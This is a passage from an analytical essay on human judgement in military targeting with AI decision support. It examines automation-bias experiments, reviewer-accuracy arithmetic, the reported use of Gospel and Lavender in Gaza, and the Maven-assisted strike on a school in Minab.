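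Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems as an Army engineering psychologist. According to Bode and Watts's account of his findings, the Army became so confident in Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. That confidence rested partly on doubtful official statistics, which credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, while a congressional report put its success against Scuds at under 9 per cent. Automatic mode required more expertise, because operators had to recognise the rare cases in which the software was wrong and had few opportunities to influence what it did.

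This is close to what Schwarz describes, but the lieutenant had only just finished training, so he hadn't lost his judgement through years of relying on the machine. The Army had changed the job so that a newcomer could do it without first acquiring that judgement. Psychologists who looked only for a decline in individual operators would have missed this change.

After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get permission from the air force before firing. Hawley wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask. Training became slightly longer but otherwise changed little. The Army therefore made friendly fire less likely but did little to help crews understand the system.

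Ding (2024) examines the *Vincennes* and 2003 Patriot shootdowns along with two later cases, and argues that senior procurement officials and defence contractors made the software choices that most affected the risk of an accident. He doesn't deny that operators also made errors. On this view, better-trained crews would still have been working around faults that others had built in. The missile category supports his argument, since operators didn't choose it. But officers decided how much to train the crews and which mode to use, so procurement can't account for everything.

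### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems, from short-range guns such as Phalanx to ballistic-missile interceptors, and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision and now have "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The machine does most of the work, but the operator must still work out within seconds whether to trust its output.

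In automatic mode, several short-range weapon systems reportedly need about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, which is too short for anyone to weigh evidence. A crew can still exercise judgement before it switches the system on, as with Phalanx. Bode and Watts give less weight to such earlier decisions because they regard the moment of use as decisive. They also argue that governments have come to accept a smaller human role as normal by operating these systems for decades with little debate.

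The evidence for a steady decline is less secure. Bode and Watts worked from public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and they acknowledge that crews may not always use a system's automatic mode. Their four detailed cases are all disasters, so they can't show how often crews correctly overruled a machine. They also don't compare these crews with crews who had little automation, who made serious mistakes too. One night in July 1943, for example, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 transport planes carrying American paratroopers.

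Some of the disasters may have had little to do with automation. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, after warnings that cruise missiles were on their way. The crew couldn't reach its commanders and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system manually, because an airliner's flight wouldn't match the software's definition of a cruise missile. Fear, isolation and a failed radio link would explain the decision to fire at least as well as adaptation to a machine.

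### How far training can restore understanding

Bode and Watts say that operators have meaningful control only if they know how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and can question the machine's choice of target. They consider rigorous training necessary for this but not sufficient. Patriot's record doesn't show what better training would achieve, because the Army cut training before 2003 and didn't change it substantially afterwards.

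To test which skills airline pilots retain when they work with automation, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them through routine and unusual tasks in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying the amount of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those who usually kept their minds on the flight while the automation flew the aircraft tended to retain these thinking skills better.

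If targeting is similar, an experienced analyst who goes back to raw video may soon recognise a launcher again. The habit of asking what else is in the picture, or why the software ranked this vehicle so high, would be harder to recover and need regular practice. People can learn to work well with automation, so the effects Schwarz claims are not inevitable. But the pilots had all learned to fly before they relied on automation, and refresher training can only restore what someone once knew. A new analyst would first have to learn to read imagery without Maven, which takes up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

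## When people follow the machine and when they overrule it

An analyst who has learned to read raw imagery can disagree with the software but may still accept its output. Schwarz's third premise is that operators defer to the machine. Psychologists have found that many people do, while many others reject advice that was better than their own judgement, but few of the people they studied select military targets as part of their job.

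### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, causes two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a fuel lorry as a target because the software has labelled it a missile launcher, even though the video shows its fuel tank. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. If the software draws no box around a family walking into the warehouse, an analyst who relies on the boxes may never notice them.

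In a 1999 study using a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found two kinds of error among people whose computer monitored the instruments for them. When the computer failed to flag an event, these people were more likely to miss it than people who had no such help. Some also followed the computer's recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted them. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, applied this concern to military decision support in a 2004 paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. She argued that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that tight deadlines can make this worse.

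Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS *Vincennes* as an example, on the grounds that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But Aegis couldn't determine the type of aircraft, and the crew's false report that the aircraft was descending looks more like confusion than distrust of the display.

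The same person can trust a machine too much and too little, partly because people trust machines with some questions and not with others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that it understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None reported following the robot blindly, though few people would describe themselves that way. Someone with these doubts might still accept the robot's label for a vehicle without checking it.

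*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* proposes another possible reason, which is that people average their own judgment with the machine's. Suppose an analyst counts 100 vehicles in a convoy, the software counts 140, and the analyst reports 120. The analyst gave the software too little weight if its count was right, and too much if it mistook shadows for vehicles. Telling this analyst to trust the software more would reduce the first error but increase the second.

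### Cadets and civilians

The most direct evidence about soldiers comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and volunteered in return for a tiny amount of extra credit. They had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

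After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

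The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide. Cadets gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and civilians an 18.2 per cent chance, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

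The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. This is a sensible way to treat advice, and it is the study's best evidence that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. (The comparisons are safer than the levels, because the paper's summary tables put the overall rate of changed answers about twice as high.)

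But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following a well-tested adviser, so some of the cadets' apparent resistance to automation bias may just reflect their greater skill. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but this only partly addresses the problem because five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

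Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explains the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were American and mostly men, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also took part three years later, and many people first used a chatbot in that time. Testing the same cadets before and after their training would better show its effect.

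The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 45 per cent of them, which should give about 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, nearly the same number, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as averse. The experiment is therefore a fair guide to how often cadets abandoned a right answer, but not to how often they refused to correct a wrong one.

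### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a larger experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. It tested whether people who know a little about AI trust it most, just as beginners in many subjects overestimate their own ability. Horowitz and Kahn asked participants about their knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it, then combined the answers into a single score.

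People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion among those who know the least, automation bias among those who know a little, and appropriate trust among the knowledgeable.

The curve is convincing, but the labels are less so. People who knew more about AI, whose trust was supposedly appropriate, changed their answers less often than people who knew little about it and were supposedly averse. The analysis also counts changes together whether the advice was right or wrong, so it can't show which changes were mistakes. It would take accuracy figures for each group to show that knowledge of AI made people better at choosing when to listen.

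Knowledge of AI may also matter less than knowledge of aircraft. In both experiments, people who had done well in practice had the most reason to stand by their own answers, and in the nine-country experiment they did change them less. An army that wants analysts to catch the software's mistakes might do better to teach them more about vehicles than about neural networks.

### A robot with random opinions

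People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments, one with 135 people from a university sample and one with 423 people online. Participants played a drone operator and read a reminder that their mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

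A robot then gave its opinion. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the laboratory 72 per cent of first answers were correct, but accuracy dropped to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online it dropped from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

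The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their minds no more often with a life-sized humanoid in the room than with the same figure on a screen, and online participants deferred to a plain text box nearly as often (65 per cent) as to a talking humanoid (68 per cent). This gives only slight support to Johnson's worry that people will trust human-like machines too much. People deferred more often when they were unsure of their first answer and when they thought the robot was intelligent. They were somewhat more reluctant to reverse a judgement that the people in the image were civilians, which suggests that they took the imaginary deaths seriously.

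Holbrook and colleagues think participants might reasonably have inferred that a robot that disagreed half the time was faulty, but that would have been difficult to infer. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should expect to disagree about a third of the time with an independent adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. Over 12 rounds, that means about four disagreements instead of six, which is too small a difference to support a firm conclusion. Participants also never found out which of their answers were correct.

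The task mostly tested memory. Participants couldn't look at the marked images again, so their only evidence besides the robot was a faint recollection. Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. An analyst would be in a similar position after glimpsing something in a video that can no longer be retrieved, with only the software's label to go on.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

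Puzzles with definite answers avoid the memory problem, since anyone with enough time can work them out. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, used questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to find the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five.

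In the first experiment, 121 people in a laboratory worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always confidently. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they consulted it, they adopted its right answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

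People working alone got 46 per cent of the answers right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was not. They were also more confident than those who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. An army therefore can't rely on its officers' confidence to tell whether their answers are right.

The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. Most people working alone also got these questions wrong, usually by choosing the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm done by a faulty chatbot, and it is still large.

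A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. This made almost no difference to how often they followed wrong answers (72 per cent with the limit and 75 per cent without), which counts against the view that time pressure makes people defer. Across all three experiments, however, people under the time limit rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one only 6 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without the limit. Some resisted the chatbot but had no time to work out the right answer. Military operations involve other kinds of time pressure, which a 30-second puzzle can't reproduce.

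The third experiment is more encouraging. Some of its 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. This means they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. However, they still followed most of the wrong answers, and it is unclear whether the money or the feedback helped, because they received both together.

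Targeting staff have stronger motives than a 20-cent bonus, but they seldom get such clear feedback. Whoever assesses the damage from above after a strike may not learn who was in the building. When an analyst rejects a target, there may be no later evidence that the decision was right. Analysts can therefore work for months without learning when they were right to disagree with the software.

### Experts doing their own work

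Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offer the best reason to doubt that professionals would behave like these volunteers. They reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and tried to work out why some found automation bias and others didn't. They counted nine that did and four that didn't, though their list of nine includes one study twice.

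Many of the studies that found automation bias tested crowd workers, who are paid small sums for online tasks, on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. They have no stake in the answer and earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three other studies also tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias than the studies of crowd workers did.

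In two of the review's studies, people with relevant training still showed automation bias, but their tasks had little to do with their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. This suggests that avoiding the bias depends on caring about the answer as well as on knowledge. The comparison rests on a small number of studies that differ in many other ways, and only 12 of the 41 papers in the review's main table tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

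A targeting analyst has knowledge and a serious stake in the answer, so this is fairly good news. But a professional with a long queue to clear may start working like a crowd worker, aiming mainly to finish. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that searching images is tiring, and that tired people tend to look only at what the AI has highlighted. This leads to errors of omission, which none of the four recent experiments measured. In each, participants responded to advice about a question already in front of them.

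Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect ordinary people to identify aircraft differently from the junior personnel who do it for a living. Their later study with Samotin counts against this, since even cadets, who are not yet officers, followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. Students and online volunteers may therefore be poor stand-ins for targeting staff.

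Cadets are closer, but they did the aircraft task for a few minutes with an adviser they had never used before, so their results can't show whether people become co-machinistic over months of daily work with one system. The experiments may also have made deference less likely than it is at work, because the cadets and Holbrook's participants had to commit to an answer before they received advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the software's box and label from the start. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view.

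The accuracy of the advice matters too. It was wrong about half the time in these experiments, and a fielded system should do far better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because checking seems pointless when the last 200 checks found nothing. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also learned in training to trust their system, so an army can train people to defer to a machine even if they wouldn't do so in a laboratory.

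Schwarz's third premise is therefore true of some people in some conditions. People defer most when they can't judge the question themselves, can't look at the evidence again and never learn the result. Skilled people who can check the evidence and care about the answer defer much less.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Deferring less isn't always an improvement, since a reviewer who overrules the machine may be wrong. Suppose that a system is right 90 per cent of the time. A human reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct outputs. The accuracy after review is:

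accuracy = 0.9(1 − *f*) + 0.1*c*

This is higher than 0.9 only if 0.1*c* is greater than 0.9*f*, so *c* must be more than nine times *f*. If the reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the correct outputs, accuracy falls to 88.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 that were wrong but spoils 45 of the 900 that were right, which leaves 885 correct.

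The requirement becomes stricter as the system improves:

| System's accuracy | *c* must be more than | Most correct outputs a reviewer can overrule without lowering accuracy, if they catch 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 times *f* | 7.5% |
| 90% | 9 times *f* | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 times *f* | 1.6% |
| 99% | 99 times *f* | 0.3% |

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 20 per cent of its wrong answers and 7 per cent of its right ones. If every rejection of a wrong answer had led to the right one, these participants would have raised the accuracy of a chatbot that was right half the time to about 56 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of a 90 per cent system to about 85 per cent. Even the participants who received money and feedback would have lowered the better system's accuracy to about 87 per cent. People would probably behave differently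 with a better system, but they would have to become much more selective about which answers they rejected for their review to raise its accuracy.

The formula assumes that each choice is binary, so that rejecting a wrong output always produces the right one. That holds for "friendly or hostile", but not when the software has chosen among ten types of vehicle, because a reviewer who correctly rejects "launcher" may then pick another wrong label. The formula also leaves out the answer "I can't tell", which is often the best one an analyst can give. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people are less willing to give that answer once they have AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

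Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all recommendations to strike. The reviewer who lowers accuracy to 88.5 per cent prevents 30 wrongful strikes but lets 45 legitimate targets escape. The review is worth having if a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target. Most people would put the ratio far higher when the wrongful strike kills a family and the missed target is an empty lorry. They might put it lower if the target is a launcher about to fire on a city. A commander who judged reviewers only by accuracy would remove this one and get 30 more wrongful strikes.

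## How speed and volume affect human approval of targets

A reviewer can prevent a wrongful strike only if there is time to examine the evidence. Schwarz's fourth premise is that targeting systems give operators too little time. Systems in use are a better test of this than Shaw and Nave's timed puzzles. In war, reviewers can lack time because a weapon fires before anyone could intervene, because software proposes more targets than the staff can examine, or because commanders demand a pace that would rush people whatever equipment they had. These are separate problems, though critics of military AI often treat them as one. Hiring more reviewers would shorten a long queue of targets but would not give anyone time to stop a gun that fires within seconds.

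### Weapons that leave no time

Nobody can consider each shot from a gun that has a few seconds to stop a missile. This was true of the air-defence systems whose accidents Bode and Watts studied, and it will be true of some future weapons. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators he hoped a space-based interceptor could destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before it released decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. As with Phalanx, people would have to make their judgements beforehand, because during the 90 seconds they could do little more than let the interception go ahead.

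At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace its autonomy directive was never designed for. If software could pass targets directly to such munitions, people choosing targets on land might end up with as little time to decide as air defence operators have.

A decision-support system produces a list of proposed targets that people can review later. If it proposes 500 targets overnight, all 500 will still be on the list in the morning. Some targets, such as missile launchers, may have moved by then, which is a reason to hurry, but the system's speed doesn't affect how soon they move.

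### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known reports of rushed approval come from Israel's war in Gaza and concern two systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

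Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said that early in the war the system marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. After a manual check of several hundred names found the system about 90 per cent accurate, commanders let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and officers usually checked only that the target was a man. The officers also said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants.

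If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. How many of them died is unknown, since being listed didn't mean a person had been attacked. The check measured affiliation with an armed group, which doesn't by itself determine whether it is lawful to attack a particular person at home with their family.

The officers' account describes a machine that people could have kept up with. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. A hundred officers spending a full hour on each name would have needed 46 such days. That is slow for an army that wants to strike at once, but it is a familiar staffing problem. The officers also said that their superiors kept demanding more targets, and that the length of the list depended on the score at which a person counted as a militant. Commanders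 could have shortened the list by raising that score.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

Some later evidence counts against this denial. The *Guardian* published a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer of Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new members of armed groups from the characteristics of known ones. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the military had adopted an unproven AI system for finding targets on a vast scale. The newspaper also found an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military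 acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October 2023.

There is therefore good evidence that Israel used software to help find people to attack and loosened the rules on attacking them. The 20 seconds and the 10 per cent error rate still come mainly from unnamed officers, and other units may have worked differently. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, presents it as a general fact that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" approving a strike, but this is based on what a few officers said about their own work. Hehir belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

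### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, divides the day by the number of strikes and concludes that each decision had about 86 seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure applies only if one person decides every case in turn.

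Suppose instead that 20 reviewers are on duty throughout the 24 hours. Together they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes, or 28.8 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If each target has to pass an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, and the reviewers are divided equally among those stages, each stage gets 9.6 minutes. If there are only 20 reviewers in total, each working a 12-hour shift, these times halve. Even so, 9.6 minutes is nearly 30 times as long as the 20-second check that the Israeli officer described. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

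The number of reviewers an army needs on duty is the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. Rounded up to whole people, it comes to this:

| Time for each review | Reviewers on duty for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers on duty for 1,000 targets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 84 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 500 |
| 2 hours | 84 | 2,000 |

Any large military could staff the reviews in the middle column. If approvals are rapid at that volume, the military may have assigned too few reviewers, or its rules may require very little checking. The volume in the last column is harder to staff but not purely hypothetical, since Hehir cites reports that the United States aims to be able to make 1,000 strikes in an hour. At some volume, a military has to either give up the half-hour review or strike fewer targets.

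The 86-second figure also comes from confusing the pace of strikes with the pace of review. Planners can spend months checking a barracks and then hit it in the same minute as 50 other targets. They presumably check most targets for the first day of a planned war well in advance, so the number hit that day is little evidence of how long anyone studied each one.

Intelligence goes out of date, so someone has to check each target again shortly before the attack. If a planned war has 1,000 targets for the first day, all of these final checks fall within the same few days. Maven's creators promised that it would save analysts time, and these checks would be a good use of that time.

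### What officials have said about AI in the Iran war

American officials have confirmed that AI assisted the strikes on Iran. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI gave the military an advantage in "targeting cycles", among other things. The head of Central Command, which carried out the American attacks, promised that humans make the final decisions. In these statements, neither official said which targets the software proposed or how long anyone spent on them.

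According to Hehir, the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. This figure counts targets hit by two countries with different systems, so it doesn't show how many AI chose.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian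 school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist said in March that nobody had independently confirmed those figures.

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was responsible, but the government hasn't publicly accepted this. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that American forces had not made every possible check on whether the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

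The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly and had looked like a school for about eight years, unlike a missile launcher hidden under netting, which can fool a careful analyst.

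The most detailed account of how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said an American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, from which planners draw their targets. The database still classified the school as a Guard facility. Before the war, the site went into Maven with that classification and emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

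The same officials said the White House had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. Some personnel at Central Command also relied too heavily on the software, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why.

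Palantir replied that others are responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates that its software failed in the Minab strike. If both sides are right, the staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. This resembles an error of omission, because people could take the lack of a warning on the screen as a sign that someone, or some system, had checked the site.

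Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that search the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, the software could have helped earlier, though that doesn't make Palantir responsible for the missing check.

### Did Maven choose the school?

In April, Gupta cited a former senior defence official who had warned the *Washington Post* against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, since the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Bloomberg later supported part of that warning, reporting that people had classified the site as military long before Maven handled it, so the software didn't discover a school and mistake it for a base.

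The phrase "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets" could equally mean that software ranked the school highly or that planners chose it from a list they had loaded into Maven. In that second case, the platform may only have displayed an old mistake more conveniently. The officials have not said publicly which happened, how long anyone reviewed the site, or whether that person saw a recent picture.

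The officials also have an interest in blaming software and budget cuts, because this draws attention away from the people who maintained the database and approved the strike. Palantir has the opposite interest, and its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's politically engaged newsletter *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight* (2026).

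The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could answer some of these questions. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing. The report had not appeared by late November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress include measures intended to force its release.

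Old data can lead to a strike on the wrong building without any AI. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA got the address of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong and databases did not show the embassy's correct location. The Minab strike may be the same kind of mistake at a higher tempo. Higher volume still matters, because it creates more chances for an outdated entry to lead to a strike. If 1 per cent of a database is badly out of date, a campaign of 50 targets drawn from it at random has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such entry, while a campaign of 1,000 would include about ten on average.

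More time alone might not have saved the school. A reviewer who spent half an hour looking only at the database entry would still have approved the building as a Guard facility. With a satellite image from any of the previous eight years, the reviewer might have seen the soccer pitch within a minute. The target was a fixed building and the United States chose the date of the attack, so the shortage of time in the last days of February resulted from the commanders' plan, not from Maven or Iran.

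### The staff who would have checked

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to look for schools, map where civilians live, assess who may be present at a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts reduced several of them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one.

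Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning, so a larger staff might not have been asked to review it either. They said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. But looking for civilian buildings near a target was part of the teams' job, and the school was visible in commercial images.

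The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) had already examined the wider programme in a review dated 13 May. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the review found the Pentagon had made progress until early 2025 on its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, including by setting up a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Officials then proposed eliminating or shrinking major parts of the plan. Although no formal decision had been made, meetings stopped, staff left or moved elsewhere, and some funding ended. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the review warned that the department might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires it to have.

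Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon still wanted to reduce civilian harm. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's review was a "whitewash". The review assessed how the Pentagon carried out a programme, so it can't establish what caused a particular strike, but it shows from inside the department that the number of people assigned to check for civilians was falling before the war greatly increased the number of targets.

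One official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. That remark doesn't show that Hegseth cut the teams because he expected software to do their work, so it doesn't fully support the magazine's claim that he replaced the staff with AI. But the official did express the same confidence that some Central Command personnel reportedly had. Senior commanders were apparently less sure that they could do without the teams. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that when Hegseth asked them about the cuts in 2025, all of them said he should keep the programme intact. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration.

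Commanders and governments can also increase the number of strikes by changing the rules. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam (*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026) that the Trump administration had lowered the level at which an officer can authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Such changes often coincide with new technology, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. For example, Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars counted 64 strikes there attributed to American forces over the previous two years, and 153 over the following two. The civilian deaths it documented rose from at least 25 to at least 79. *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026), which relays these figures from The Intercept, adds that the United States loosened its targeting rules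 and moved approval further down the chain of command in the same period. The figures therefore can't show what Maven contributed.

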